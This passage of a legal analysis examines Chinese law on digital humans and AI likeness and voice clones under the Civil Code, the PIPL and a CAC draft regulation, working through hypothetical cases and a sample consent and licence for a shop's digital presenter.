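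The draft more likely treats a digital human as depicting a real person if people can identify that person from it, rather than if it merely looks similar. This reading matches Article 1018 of the Civil Code, which bases the likeness right on recognition. A regulator's measure needs a basis in higher law, so a ban on mere similarity would be difficult to defend. Sun Mingxi, a vice-president of the Beijing Internet Court, told 光明日报 that the draft was aimed at the risks of highly lifelike figures, including confusion over whose image people are seeing. The newspaper describes the rule as extending the Civil Code's protection to "digital doubles". Still, a lawyer with a close case is safer working from the official Chinese wording, since one phrase could decide the outcome.

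If identification is the test, Article 8 would change little about who counts as depicted, because the Civil Code already forbids making or using a recognisable likeness without consent, unless the law provides otherwise. The draft would mainly give the regulator its own rule to enforce, so a depicted person would not always have to sue. It might also raise the standard of consent. In 光明日报's paraphrase, separate consent seems to be required for recognisable figures as well as for the use of data, so even a lookalike made without any of the person's data would need it. That reading is uncertain, because Chen's summary mentions only modelling on a person's likeness or voice without consent.

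### A near-double of a star

Suppose a cosmetics seller orders a digital host who looks like the actress Wu Yue, but with slightly wider eyes and a different name. If shoppers believe they are watching Wu, or understand that the figure is meant to be her, they have identified her, and the law is fairly clear that the wider eyes do not help the seller. If the supplier worked from photographs of Wu, she may also have a claim about her personal information.

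The law is less clear if viewers only remark that the host looks a bit like Wu. In the voice case, the court described how the synthetic voice first made people think of Yin, who then connected it with her and finally identified her. A near-double may only make people think of the star. None of the eight cases in the court's collection decides whether that would be enough for a face.

The setting would probably matter a great deal, as it did for the educator. A host who uses Wu's catchphrases, wears a costume from her best-known role or sells a brand she endorses is easier to connect with her. Huang advises retailers to consider getting permission to use a performer's likeness, voice, name and performance image whenever a figure is based on the performer or highly similar to them. He also warns that an existing endorsement contract does not automatically allow the brand to make a digital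 human. A company that follows this cautious advice will sometimes pay for a licence it did not need.

The seller might scan a real woman who happens to resemble Wu and who agrees to everything. She has her own likeness right, and it would be harsh to stop her from licensing her face because somebody famous has a similar one. But if the seller styles and advertises her digital copy as Wu, her consent cannot replace Wu's. Mondaq expects the draft's consent rule to be particularly relevant to "lookalike" spokespeople, but doesn't discuss lookalikes who have consented. A court would probably look at how the seller presented the figure.

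### A face blended from three actors

A drama studio gives an image model photographs of three actors and asks for a hero with the eyes of one, the jaw of another and the smile of the third. Each actor whom viewers can recognise in the result has a likeness claim, even if the other two are unrecognisable. Viewers often think they recognise someone, and 孙 found comments under popular AI dramas complaining that the male lead seemed to contain a particular star's face. Such comments are some evidence of recognition, but a few fans' suspicions do not prove that the public would identify the actor.

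If viewers recognise none of the three actors, the likeness claims probably fail, as Liao's did. The actors' personal information claims look much stronger. The studio collected photographs of their faces and used software to analyse and combine the features, which is close to what the face-swapping company did to Liao's videos. On that reasoning, the studio needed consent from all three, even though the finished hero looks like none of them.

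That assumes someone can show which photographs the studio used. Liao could compare the original videos with the templates and show that the clothes, lighting and cuts were the same. An actor who suspects blending usually has only the new face as evidence. Qihai's pending lawsuit over *Peach Blossom Hairpin* may provide some guidance, but her complaint is about a fairly direct copy.

The law is much less certain when the studio supplies no photographs and only types a prompt such as "handsome man, about thirty". The model then produces a face influenced by thousands of actors in its training data. The company that trained the model may have processed those actors' personal information during training. The Liao case doesn't settle whether the model processes that information again each time it generates a face, because the company in that case worked directly on videos of one known person.

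Some scholars think the existing categories fit such faces poorly. 南方都市报 (2026), in *明星频繁“被AI撞脸”，学界建议*, reported the view that courts cannot simply apply the logic of static rights in one's image and name to AI. Another scholar proposed starting from the value that a digital persona creates and working back to decide who should get what share and what rights. This might be a sensible way to pay many actors whose faces helped to train a model, but it would not help a studio decide whether its hero depicts one of them. The recognition test, though vague, is still more useful for that decision.

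### A cartoon with a well-known voice

The Civil Code protects a person's voice even if the figure using it looks like nobody real. Yin won her case over a product that had no face. If a company clones a famous dubbing actor's voice for a cartoon cat-girl, and the actor's followers recognise it, the company needs the actor's permission. This is among the clearest points in the law on AI copies. A licence from the studio that owns the actor's old recordings is not enough, as Yin's case against the media company showed.

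The drawing may also depict a real person. A cartoon can be a likeness if people recognise the person in it, as the photographers' group did. A familiar voice could make recognition more likely, since viewers who know the actor's voice may then notice a resemblance in the cat-girl's eyebrows. Courts might then consider the face and voice together, as the Beijing court considered the celebrity's name, pictures and character traits together in the bookkeeping app case.

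The draft is less certain to apply. The definition that 中国之声 quoted requires a figure to simulate human appearance. A cat-girl with a human face and body probably qualifies, but a talking teapot probably doesn't. Sun Mingxi's emphasis on lifelike figures suggests that cartoons were not the main concern. The actor could still use the Civil Code to object to the teapot.

Dubbing is a harder case. Dubbing actors change their voices for different roles, and audiences may know a cartoon detective's voice without knowing who performs it. The Beijing court's test requires a connection with the natural person, so recognizing the character alone should not be enough. Fans who know the cast could make that connection, and the actor can rely on them because the court referred to the relevant field.

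The company might also hire an impressionist and clone the impression, with the impressionist's consent and without using the famous actor's recordings. Yin's case would help the actor less here, because the court there considered it important that the software company had used only her voice. The educator's case may help more, because the court's summary focuses on how the synthetic voice sounded and what listeners would believe, without tracing the recordings behind it. If the test is whether listeners recognize the actor, a good enough impression should need the actor's permission too. No case in the collection tests this, and a broad rule would burden people who naturally sound like someone famous.

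### An invented face that matches a stranger

Some digital humans depict no real person. In one case in the Beijing court's collection, a former employee had sold models of two digital humans online, one of which had more than 4.4 million followers. The court found that the figures did not come directly from real people and that the production team had made its own artistic choices about line, colour and design. It treated them as works of art, and the companies behind them won on copyright, with no one's likeness at issue.

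An invented face may turn out to match a real person's. For example, a studio might generate a villain for an AI drama who looks so much like a warehouse worker in Chengdu that people ask her why she is in it, though the studio has never heard of her. In 孙's article, the lawyer Wang Jun explained that supposedly original characters often come from models trained on human faces, so they can closely match a real person. For this reason, he thinks the likeness right can cover even a randomly generated face if the public connects it with someone.

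Wang's view is plausible, but the Civil Code's wording leaves room for the opposite one. A likeness is the external image of a specific person, and the studio can argue that the villain is not an image of the worker, just as a photograph of one identical twin is not a photograph of the other. In the photographers' group, the picture came from the woman's own profile photograph and the chat around it pointed to her, but the warehouse worker has no such evidence. Article 8 of the draft may not help her much, because it is unclear whether a coincidental resemblance that her friends recognise is "enough to identify" her.

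She also faces the problem of how many people must recognize her. Wang refers to recognition by the public, while the Beijing court accepted recognition by members of a chat group. If recognition by acquaintances is always enough, almost any realistic face could count as depicting one of China's 1.4 billion people. A court would probably want more than a resemblance, such as a matching name or job, or evidence that the studio used her pictures in its material.

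The studio could not have asked for her consent, because it did not know she existed. It can check a new face against well-known actors but not against everyone, and it can keep its prompts and drafts to show how it created the face. If she sued, its ignorance might protect it from paying damages, as a lack of fault protected three of the companies Yin sued. Once she writes to the studio with her photograph, it can no longer say it did not know, and continuing to use the face becomes much riskier.

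## Which permissions the law requires

A company that makes a digital human of a real person usually needs two permissions, and it can have either one without the other. The Civil Code requires the person's consent to make, use and publish a recognisable likeness or voice. The PIPL requires a lawful basis for handling the person's data, which for face scans and voiceprints normally means separate consent.

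An older overview of virtual humans by Han Kun gives "Meet GU", a digital double of the skier Eileen Gu (谷爱凌), as an example of a virtual human based on a real person. A brand that made such a double today would need Gu's permission to publish a figure people recognise as her, and her separate consent to use the scans it was made from. The overview contrasts Meet GU with the virtual singers Hatsune Miku (初音未来) and Luo Tianyi (洛天依), which it says correspond to no real person. Their looks are invented, but their developers built the singing voices from recordings of real voice actresses. A company creating a similar singer in China now would have to consider both permissions for the voice.

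### Permission for a likeness or voice

Article 1019 of the Civil Code forbids anyone to make, use or publish a person's likeness without that person's consent, unless the law provides otherwise. Courts apply the same protection to voices by analogy. Because the article covers making a likeness, a studio can break the rule before anyone outside the studio sees the digital figure. An actor who lets a studio build a test model has not, by doing so, agreed to its release.

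The rule applies whether or not anyone profits. China's previous civil law forbade using a person's likeness for profit without consent, and the Civil Code dropped the profit condition when it took effect in 2021. A fan who publishes a free digital human of a singer therefore needs the singer's permission, unless an exception applies.

Under the same article, a photographer who holds the copyright in a portrait still needs the sitter's consent to publish, copy or exhibit it. An advertising agency could hold a valid copyright licence for a model's photographs and still have no right to turn her into a livestream host. The Beijing Internet Court reached a similar result for sound recordings in Yin's case.

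Article 1019 also forbids infringing someone's likeness right by vilifying or defacing their image, or by forging it with information technology. Consent is less relevant to this ban, which is a particular problem for satire.

None of these permissions covers the personal data used to create the digital human. In his advice to retailers, Huang lists consent to use personal information separately from consent to use likeness, voice and name.

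### Consent for the data

Consent is one of seven legal bases for handling personal information in Article 13 of the PIPL. The others include performing a contract with the person, carrying out a legal duty, and reporting news in the public interest. Article 14 requires consent to be informed, voluntary and explicit, and a company must ask again if it changes the purpose, the method or the type of information. For example, a bank clerk's consent to a face scan for the office door does not cover using the clerk's face for a digital receptionist.

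The requirements are stricter for sensitive personal information. Under Article 28, the company must have a specific purpose, a sufficient need and strict protective measures. Article 29 also requires it to get separate consent. Under Article 30, the company must add to the ordinary notice an explanation of why it needs the sensitive information and how using it could affect the person.

It is less clear whether a studio can rely on a contract instead of obtaining separate consent. If an actor signs an agreement to have a digital double made, the studio could argue that it needs his face scan to perform the contract, and under Article 13 consent is unnecessary where another legal basis applies. But Article 29 requires separate consent for sensitive information without mentioning contracts. The answer could also affect whether the actor can later withdraw his permission.

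The studio's reading has some official support. In August 2026 the CAC published another draft, *大型个人信息处理者个人信息保护规定（征求意见稿）*, for companies that handle personal information on a very large scale. Article 11 requires separate consent for sensitive information when a company's legal basis for handling information is consent. The State Council's network data regulations, in force since January 2025, set out the requirement in the same way. On this reading, separate consent is a stricter form of consent, and a company with a different legal basis does not need it.

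The civil law scholar Wang Liming (王利明, 2022) sets a stricter test in *敏感个人信息保护的基本问题*, writing that companies may handle sensitive information only if they meet the conditions of "specific purpose + separate consent". The studio would be unwise to rely on the contract alone, because a judge might doubt that a scan was "necessary" for anything beyond the exact figure in the contract. The actor is already in the room, so asking for his separate consent takes little effort.

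One digital human can also require several separate consents. The August draft requires separate consent for handling sensitive information, and also for giving personal information to another company that handles it for its own purposes, sending it abroad or making it public. The PIPL already requires it for the last three. If a Shanghai studio scans an actress, gives the scan to a brand for the brand's own use and stores a copy in Singapore, it may need her separate consent for each step.

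### Article 7, clause by clause

Article 7 of the draft applies to "any organisation or individual" using a real person's sensitive personal information to build a digital human. According to state radio, it first requires them to follow existing laws and administrative regulations, then sets requirements on separate consent, withdrawal and respect for other people's rights. Huang says it also requires full notice.

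The draft names three activities:

- **Modelling (建模)** most obviously means building the digital body, face or voice from scans and recordings. It could also mean training an AI model.
- **Image generation (形象生成)** covers producing the figure's appearance, for example when a studio gives an image model an actor's photographs as a reference.
- **Scene construction (场景构建)** is the vaguest. It probably means building the setting in which the figure appears or the situation it acts out. A hospital that used a real patient's records to build a practice consultation with a digital patient might need that patient's consent under this clause, even if the figure had an invented face.

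The list ends with "and other activities" (等活动), so a company can't count on avoiding the rule by renaming its process. The phrase might also cover a singer who controls a cartoon idol through motion capture, if the system records sensitive information about her.

If "modelling" includes training a general AI model, a company that trains an image model on millions of faces so that customers can make digital humans might need separate consent from millions of people. 段 and colleagues explain that the interim measures on human-like AI require separate consent for training on the data they cover, and that companies which currently let people opt out may have to change their practice. The reported text of Article 7 is less clear about training, which suggests that the article was mainly meant for building a particular figure. According to Mondaq, however, consent will probably be relevant to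 scraped training material linked to individuals.

"Full notice" probably adds little to what the PIPL already requires. The company would have to disclose who is handling the person's information, for what purpose, how and for how long, and give the extra explanation required for sensitive information. Telling an actress that the company will use her data "for AI services" would be too vague if the plan was for her digital double to sell face cream every night.

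### What Article 7 would add to existing rules

Article 14 of the deep synthesis rules already addresses consent. Service providers and technical supporters that offer tools for editing biometric information, such as faces and voices, must prompt their users to notify the person whose information they are editing and to obtain that person's separate consent.

Under that rule, when a user uploads a colleague's photograph to a face-swapping app, the app must remind the user to get the colleague's consent, but it doesn't have to contact the colleague. Article 7 of the draft would place the consent duty directly on anyone who uses any sensitive personal information to build a digital human. The duty could therefore apply to medical records or a person's movements as well as to faces and voices. It could also fall on the app as well as the user, because the app's software does the modelling.

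This is a smaller change than it seems, because the PIPL already applies to companies that scan faces. Even the user of the face-swapping app had a duty under the PIPL before Article 7 was drafted, unless the editing was purely for personal or family purposes, which the PIPL doesn't cover. The deep synthesis rules cite the PIPL as one of the laws they implement.

| | PIPL, Article 29 | Deep synthesis rules, Article 14 | Draft, Article 7 |
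|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Whoever decides how to handle the information | Providers and technical supporters of editing tools | Any organisation or individual building the figure |
| What triggers it | Handling sensitive personal information | Offering tools to edit faces, voices and other biometric information | Using sensitive personal information for modelling and similar work |
| What they must do | Obtain separate consent | Prompt users to notify the person and obtain separate consent | Obtain separate consent and give full notice |
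| In force? | Yes | Yes | No |

The draft's clearest addition is probably its withdrawal clause, since the PIPL requires a company to delete the data but has no express rule about the finished digital human. Article 7 would also make it harder to argue that a contract can replace separate consent. That argument would still be possible, because in Huang's paraphrase the company obtains consent "in accordance with law" (依法), and a regulator's measure cannot override the PIPL.

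### Why the press accounts differ from the text

Many people will know the consent rule from one-sentence news summaries. Li wrote that the draft requires explicit consent before anyone uses "an individual's likeness, voice or other personal data" to create a digital human, and Biometric Update used nearly the same words. Reuters' *China proposes labelling digital humans and banning virtual intimacy for minors* (2026) described a ban on using other people's personal information to create digital humans, and the version on GDN Online adds "without consent".

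Legal summaries describe the requirement more narrowly. Mok (2026), in *Legislation Roundup*, Digital Policy Alert, and 段 and colleagues all refer to separate consent for sensitive personal data. This matches Huang's paraphrase of Article 7, so these summaries are the better guide to that article.

The press accounts make the rule sound weaker by writing "explicit" consent instead of "separate" consent. The PIPL already requires all consent to be explicit, even for ordinary information such as an email address.

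Press accounts make the rule sound as if it covers more kinds of information than its text does. Suppose a publisher creates a digital storyteller with an invented face and voice, but bases its personality on a living novelist's published interviews. As Reuters describes the draft, the publisher needs her consent because it used her personal information. Under the narrower text, Article 7 probably doesn't apply, because interviews about her writing habits are not usually sensitive information. The publisher would still have to comply with the PIPL's ordinary rules, and with the rules on names if it used hers.

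The broader descriptions may combine the data clause with Article 8, which deals with figures that resemble a specific person, so they may not simply be mistakes. Chen Bing also describes the draft as covering likeness and voice, and 段 and colleagues, who describe the data clause accurately, add that the draft sets detailed authorisation rules for both. Summarising the two articles together makes sense for a newspaper, but a company drafting a form needs to know that it is asking for two different things.

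### Whether a photograph is sensitive information

Article 7 applies only to sensitive personal information, so it covers an ordinary photograph or voice clip only if the recording counts as sensitive. The PIPL lists biometric data as sensitive but does not define "biometric data". The term could cover both a portrait on an actor's website and a mathematical map of the same face, or only the map.

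On a narrow reading, the photograph is ordinary personal information until software extracts features that can identify the person. European data protection law takes roughly this approach. The extraction also mattered in a Chinese case decided before the PIPL. A safari park in Hangzhou had photographed a visitor, Guo Bing (郭兵), for his annual pass and later wanted to use the picture for face recognition. In April 2021 the city's intermediate court held that turning the photograph into face-recognition data went beyond the park's purpose in collecting it.

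The broader reading applies the PIPL's general test for sensitive information, which is how easily misuse could harm someone. A clear selfie may meet that test now that a few photographs can be enough to make a convincing replica. But almost every clear selfie would then be sensitive, and a photo-sharing app might need separate consent for ordinary holiday pictures.

China's national standard on sensitive personal information, GB/T 45574-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It is recommended rather than mandatory, according to Morgan Lewis' *China’s New Standard on Sensitive Personal Information Goes Into Effect November 1* (2025). The firm's earlier note, *China Issues New National Standard on Security Requirements for Sensitive Personal Information* (2025), describes the standard's requirements as closely aligned with the PIPL. A studio that follows the standard has good evidence that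 it took care, but a court can still disagree with the studio's reading of the PIPL.

The standard probably fits the narrow reading better. A 2024 guide from the national committee for data security standards described biometric information as the result of technically processing someone's physical or behavioural traits, and gave faces and voiceprints as examples. "Voiceprint" suggests extracted features, but "face" could mean either a picture or the measurements taken from it. The guide also advised companies to consider whether ordinary information becomes sensitive when combined. For example, ten thousand clips of one livestreamer, sorted by expression and tone of voice, pose a greater risk to her than any single clip.

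Scholars have also argued for considering context, though Wang Liming would still decide mainly by the statutory test. Yang Weiqin's (杨惟钦, 2024) *敏感个人信息告知同意规则的制度逻辑、规范解释与补强* argues that sensitivity and risk change over time, and that the consent rule should adjust so that companies use information in line with the risks people expected. An actor who sends a headshot to a casting agency expects the agency to show it to directors, but doesn't expect software to animate it so that he appears to speak.

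This debate matters less than it seems for most digital humans, because voice-cloning systems have to learn the speaker's timbre and rhythm, and systems that build a speaking head from photographs have to learn the shape of the face. Huang thinks that collecting a performer's facial features, voice data, movements and habits of speech to train a model or create a digital human is very likely to involve sensitive information. The safest time to ask for separate consent is therefore before the first upload, even if the photographs only become sensitive later.

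Some uses are harder to classify. An artist might sculpt a digital head from magazine photographs without using software to measure the face. She would need permission for the likeness, but Article 7 might not apply. Simple animation software might locate the corners of a mouth to move the lips, not to identify anyone. A company could argue that these points are not biometric data, though I doubt a regulator would have much sympathy if the result was a realistic clone.

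### Exceptions for news, teaching and public information

Article 1020 of the Civil Code allows people to use a likeness without consent in five situations, as long as they act reasonably:

- They use a likeness that the person has already made public, as far as necessary, for personal study, art appreciation, classroom teaching or scientific research.
- They cannot avoid making, using or publishing the likeness when reporting news.
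- A state body needs it to carry out its legal duties.
- They cannot avoid including the person when showing a particular public place.
- They act in some other way to protect the public interest or the person's own lawful interests.

Article 999 is more general, allowing reasonable use of names, likenesses and personal information for news reporting and "public opinion supervision" (舆论监督) in the public interest. The phrase roughly means the media and the public holding people and institutions to account. Anyone who uses this material unreasonably can still be liable.

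A television programme about the fake Wu Yue livestream could probably show a few seconds of the clone, since viewers need to see how convincing it was. It would have a much weaker case for making its own clone of Wu to act out the story. The programme could use the existing footage or an invented figure, so a new clone would hardly be unavoidable.

Teaching has similar limits. A lecturer could reasonably show a media literacy class a short deepfake of a politician. But a commercial education company that put a famous professor's face on its online course would be using the professor to attract customers, and would probably still need the professor's consent even if it called the video a lesson.

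The PIPL has a matching exception for news reporting and public opinion supervision. Article 27 also lets a company handle, within reasonable limits, information that a person has published themselves or that is otherwise lawfully public, unless the person clearly refuses. If the handling would have a major effect on the person's rights and interests, the company needs consent.

Article 27 is a poor basis for cloning someone from their social media. A realistic double can endorse products, insult people or ask relatives for money, so making one without consent probably has a major effect on the person. An archive that indexes an actor's published interviews by date has a better case. Article 27 also recognises clear refusals, such as the voice actors' joint statement of March 2026.

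As reported, Article 7 of the draft has no exceptions of its own. The PIPL's exceptions should still apply, because the article refers back to existing law. Stating this explicitly would help, since a cautious platform might otherwise remove a news report that shows a digital human without the depicted person's consent.

### Parody, satire and historical commentary

Neither the Civil Code nor the PIPL names parody or satire as an exception to the consent requirement. Suppose a noodle company has a food safety scandal, and a comedian publishes a realistic digital human of its chairman happily eating the contaminated noodles. The chairman will not consent, so the comedian needs an exception.

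Article 999 may help the comedian, because criticising a company over unsafe food is a form of public opinion supervision. The comedian would still have to show that this use of the chairman's likeness was reasonable. A joke that viewers immediately understand is easier to defend than a believable video in which the chairman confesses to a crime. A comedian who mocks an actor's haircut has little public interest to rely on.

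A comedian with a good public-interest argument would still have to deal with Article 1019, which bans vilifying someone's image or forging it with technology. Satire often makes people look ridiculous, and a realistic digital human is easy to describe as a forgery. 段 and colleagues report that the draft would likewise forbid vilifying or defacing people in ways that infringe their personality rights. Judges have some flexibility because the Civil Code requires them to consider the purpose, manner and consequences of the act and the occupations of both parties. But the comedian can't know in advance how a judge will weigh these factors.

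Using a person's likeness as a joke has not protected advertisers from liability. In 2018 a Beijing appeal court upheld a judgment in favour of the actor Ge You (葛优) against a travel website that had promoted hotels with stills of him slumped on a sofa in an old sitcom. Internet users had already made the pose a popular joke. The case predated the Civil Code and involved no AI, but a company that used a digital Ge You for the same purpose would have even less of an excuse.

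Using a living person's digital double in historical commentary may not qualify for the research exception, which covers the necessary use of a public likeness. For example, a documentary maker might want a retired diplomat's double to read from his published memoirs. Publishing a new speaking version of him goes well beyond studying old photographs, and it is harder to justify as necessary because the documentary could use archive footage or an actor's voice-over instead.

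Even if the diplomat agreed to every word, the regulator could still object to the documentary's content. According to Biometric Update, the draft also bans digital humans from promoting "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for views that depart from the official account of history.

The main argument for a strict consent rule is that digital humans look realistic. Li Qiangzhi (李强治) of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, warned in 光明日报 that digital identities can confuse viewers and make false advertising and fraud easier. A clip can also lose its caption and context when someone reposts it, so people who see a comedy channel's joke in a family group chat may mistake it for a confession. Sellers of fake endorsements would quickly call their videos parody, as some already use AI labels to avoid blame.

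In China, a recognisable cartoon can also be a likeness. This weakens the argument for a strict rule that satirists have other tools, such as cartoons and written jokes. A cartoonist who draws by hand may avoid the separate-consent rule for sensitive information, but still needs an exception to Article 1019.

The argument for wider exceptions is that a consent rule lets powerful people block criticism of themselves. Few executives would consent to the use of their likeness in a video about their own misconduct. The existing exceptions help journalists more than comedians or amateur historians, who may not know whether their work counts as public opinion supervision and can't afford to find out in court. CTILS's argument for lighter duties on personal creative projects also supports wider exceptions, though it does not include one for satire.

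A narrow exception seems better than either extreme. It could cover non-commercial commentary on a person's public conduct, if ordinary viewers can tell from the video itself that the scene is invented. The noodle video might qualify, but a video of a cloned actress selling skincare would not. The legislature or the Supreme People's Court would be better placed than the CAC to create this exception, because the likeness right comes from the Civil Code.

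### Five common uses

The answers below reflect current law and assume that nobody has already given permission. The draft would probably not change any of them, but it would give the CAC a more specific rule to apply.

| Use | Likeness or voice permission under the Civil Code | Separate consent under the PIPL |
|---|---|---|
| A sportswear brand scans a skier and uses her digital double in advertisements | Yes | Yes |
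| A games studio clones a well-known dubbing actor's voice for a cartoon character | Yes, for the voice | Yes, because cloning extracts features of the voice |
| A drama studio combines three actors' photographs into a face nobody recognises | Probably not | Probably yes, from all three |
| A news programme shows a few seconds of a fake celebrity livestream to explain the fraud | No, if it cannot reasonably avoid showing the likeness | No, if the use is reasonable and in the public interest |
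| A comedian publishes a realistic digital human of a company chairman to mock him | Probably yes, unless a court accepts a public-interest argument | Probably yes, with the same possible exception |

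## Obtaining, recording and checking consent

A company should have both permissions before it makes the first scan. Before asking for them, it has to work out who will hold the person's data and assess the risks, so that it can explain these to her.

In an invented example, a kitchenware shop in Hangzhou wants a digital presenter for its Douyin livestreams. It asks Lin, a sales assistant who already hosts some of the streams, to be the model, and offers her 60,000 yuan for 24 months (2,500 yuan a month) on top of her wages. A specialist company (the vendor) would scan her face, record her voice and run the finished presenter.

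The offer is high for the new market in face licensing. In October 2026, Mirafans, a website where people license their faces for AI productions, gave a reference price of 500 yuan a month for e-commerce, according to 南方都市报's *人脸生意经再调查* (2026). But Lin's regular viewers know her, and the copy would do part of her job.

### Who handles the data

The PIPL puts most of its duties on the "personal information handler", the organisation or individual that decides why and how to use the information. The shop is the handler because it decided to use Lin's face to sell saucepans. The vendor is an entrusted party only as long as it follows the shop's instructions. Article 21 requires the two companies to agree on the purpose, duration and method of the work, the types of information and the protective measures. The vendor may not pass Lin's recordings to a subcontractor, such as a speech-engine firm,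 unless the shop agrees.

If the vendor also wants to use the recordings to improve its own general speech model, it has its own purpose and becomes a second handler. The shop would then have to give Lin the vendor's name, contact details and purpose, and get her separate consent to the transfer. If the two companies decide the purpose and method together, Lin can exercise her rights against either of them, and they are jointly liable for any harm.

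The shop should therefore read the vendor's standard terms before it speaks to Lin. A clause that lets the vendor use customer material for "service improvement" could change what she has to agree to.

### The impact assessment

Article 55 of the PIPL requires a handler to carry out an impact assessment before it handles sensitive personal information, entrusts personal information to another company, or makes it public. Lin's project probably involves all three.

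Under Article 56 the assessment must cover three matters:

- whether the purpose and method are lawful, legitimate and necessary
- how the project would affect the person, and what the security risks are
- whether the protective measures are lawful, effective and in proportion to the risk

Necessity is the hardest for the shop to show, because an invented face could also sell saucepans. The shop's best answer is that viewers know Lin and trust her advice. A regulator might accept that for a presenter modelled on a familiar host, but would have more reason to doubt it if the shop had picked an employee customers had never seen.

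Someone who stole the voice model could call Lin's parents in Lin's voice and ask for money. A manager could have the digital presenter say that a cheap pan lasts for life, and customers would blame Lin. To reduce these risks, the shop might have the vendor encrypt the model, let only two named employees write scripts, and give Lin access to recordings of every stream.

The shop must keep the assessment report for at least three years. Assessment may be easier for a small shop under simplified rules that took effect on 1 September 2026 for handlers with the personal information of fewer than 100,000 people. The rules include a ready-made assessment form, according to 每经网's *国家网信办、公安部联合公布《小型个人信息处理者个人信息保护简化措施规定》* (2026). Customers count towards the limit, so a shop with ten staff and a popular membership scheme could exceed it. The rules also simplify how small handlers obtain consent, but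 the shop should still obtain separate consent, which the PIPL itself requires.

### Notice and separate consent

Article 17 requires the shop to give Lin the notice in clear language before it handles her information. The notice must include the purpose, method and storage period, the shop's contact details, and instructions for exercising her rights. Because the scans and recordings are sensitive, it must also include the extra explanation that Article 30 requires.

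A face-licensing site can ask for consent before scanning a person's face and still leave gaps in its notice. 新爪, one of these sites, first compares a person's name, identity number and phone number, then runs a liveness check to confirm that a living person is in front of the camera. The person signs a consent form for sensitive information before booking a scan at a collection point. But according to *AI短剧人脸交易与授权风险调查* (2026), an investigation by the Beijing News (新京报), the site's pages did not state who ran the collection points, who kept the scans or how the scans would be destroyed.

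Lin's notice could read:

- **Who we are:** The shop is responsible for your information. The vendor works on our instructions. Both companies' contact details are below.
- **What we will collect:** A three-dimensional scan of your face, two hours of your speech, and video of your gestures.
- **What we will do with it:** Build and run one digital presenter that sells kitchenware in our livestreams.
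- **Why we need it:** Our viewers know you. We could use an invented presenter instead, and we will do so if you refuse.
- **What could go wrong:** Someone who stole the model could make it say things you never said. Viewers may think you personally recommend everything it sells.
- **How long we will keep it:** Until the licence ends. The vendor will then delete it within 30 days.
- **Your rights:** You can ask to see, copy, correct or delete your information. You can withdraw your consent at any time by writing to the address below, and your job and wages will not change if you do.

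Below the notice, Lin would make three separate choices, each with its own signature:

1. I agree that the shop and the vendor may use my scan and recordings to build and run the presenter.
2. I agree that the shop may show the presenter to the public on the channels named in my licence.
3. I agree, or do not agree, that the vendor may use my recordings to train its other models. The project will go ahead whichever I choose.

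The second choice is there because the PIPL requires separate consent to make personal information public, and broadcasting a recognisable copy of Lin arguably does that. The third choice should start blank, and the shop can leave it out if the vendor doesn't want to train other models.

The shop could set the notice out as a table that matches each use with the information it needs. The CAC's August 2026 draft would require a "structured list" of this kind from very large handlers. The shop is far smaller, but a table would still help Lin notice if the shop later added a use.

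北京市市场监督管理局's draft Beijing standard, *信息安全 虚拟数字人安全技术要求*, would require makers of digital humans to tell people the purpose, scope and method of data collection and obtain "explicit consent" before recording their faces, voices or movements. It does not mention separate consent, so a studio that based its consent form on the standard alone could still break the PIPL.

Yan Ziqi, a campus blogger who licensed a digital likeness through Mirafans, told 南方都市报 that people may pay no more attention to these contracts than to an app's terms. Because even a good form may go unread, the shop could have someone go through the notice aloud with Lin and let her take it home for a week. The law doesn't require either step, but both would make it harder to argue later that she didn't know what she was signing.

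### The licence

The licence for Lin's likeness and voice should be a separate document from the consent form. Huang advises retailers to settle the rights, territory, channels, term, products, commercial uses, further training and what happens at the end. Applied to Lin, his list might produce these terms:

| Subject | What Lin's licence says |
|---|---|
| Rights | The shop may use Lin's likeness and voice for one digital presenter. It may call the presenter "Xiao Lin" but may not use her full name. |
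| Channels | The shop may use the presenter in livestreams on its own Douyin account and in clips from those streams. It may not use it on other apps or on screens in the shop. |
| Territory | The shop may aim the streams only at customers in mainland China. |
| Term and fee | The licence lasts 24 months from the first broadcast and does not renew itself. The shop pays 60,000 yuan for the term, separately from Lin's wages. |
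| Products | The presenter may sell kitchenware that Lin has tried. It may not sell food, medicine or financial products. |
| Retraining | The vendor may use the existing recordings to correct faults. It may not build a second presenter, combine Lin with anyone else or use her recordings in other models. |
| Transfer | The shop may not lend, sell or license the presenter to anyone else. |
| Leaving the job | If Lin stops working for the shop, the shop takes the presenter offline unless she agrees in writing to continue. |
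| The end | The shop takes the presenter offline on the last day and removes the clips within 30 days. The vendor deletes the scans, recordings and model within the same period and sends Lin a record of the deletion. |

The line on products protects Lin as well as the shop's customers. A lawyer quoted by 南方都市报 warned that people whose AI figures endorse products they have never used may face problems under advertising law. 新爪 similarly asks performers which kinds of scene they will allow, such as villains, deaths, intimate scenes or mocking comedy. Buyers may not use a performer's face in any kind of scene the performer has left unticked. Many people, young and old, have refused death scenes.

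If the vendor trained a general speech model on thousands of voices including Lin's, deleting her recordings would not remove their effect on the model. Excluding them from the start is much easier, so the line on retraining and the third choice on the consent form should be consistent. 新爪 said in October 2026 that its current licences do not include model training and that a licence for one project does not cover a sequel or spin-off.

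The licence can also give the shop the copyright in the presenter's design and clips, but that would not let the shop keep using Lin's recognisable face after the 24 months. Other rules apply if she withdraws consent or ends the licence early, and the shop can't avoid them by describing the fee as payment for a full term.

The Beijing draft standard would require a record of what was deleted, when, by whom and how, and a test to confirm that nobody can recover the data. Lin could ask for the same record for the last line of the table.

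### Article 1021 and unclear terms

If the parties to a likeness licence disagree about the meaning of its terms on using the likeness, Article 1021 of the Civil Code requires the court to choose the reading that favours the depicted person. The rule can extend to voice licences by analogy. Suppose Lin's licence had simply allowed "online sales", and the shop put the presenter on a second shopping app. The shop could argue that the app is online, while Lin could say they had only discussed Douyin. If the court found both readings reasonable, it should choose hers.

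Under the Civil Code, courts must also read unclear standard terms against whoever supplied them. This would usually lead to the same result when the shop supplies a printed form. Article 1021 goes further, because it would favour Lin even if her own lawyer had written the unclear sentence.

The article doesn't let a court ignore clear wording, so if the licence named both apps, Lin could not use the article to remove one. It refers to terms on using the likeness, so a dispute about when the shop must pay her probably falls outside it.

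Consent terms can be clear and still unfair. 新京报 obtained a face-licensing platform's template contract, which covered AI modelling, drama production, publicity, commercial operation and "all related" situations. It also barred the person from claiming that the platform and its partners had infringed their likeness, voice, name or any other personality right by using the face within the licence. Dai Yue, a lawyer who reviewed the contract for the newspaper, thought this bar might be void because it was a standard term excluding a party's main rights. She also questioned why a face licence covered names and voices, since AI dramas rarely use the name or voice of an ordinary person whose face they license.

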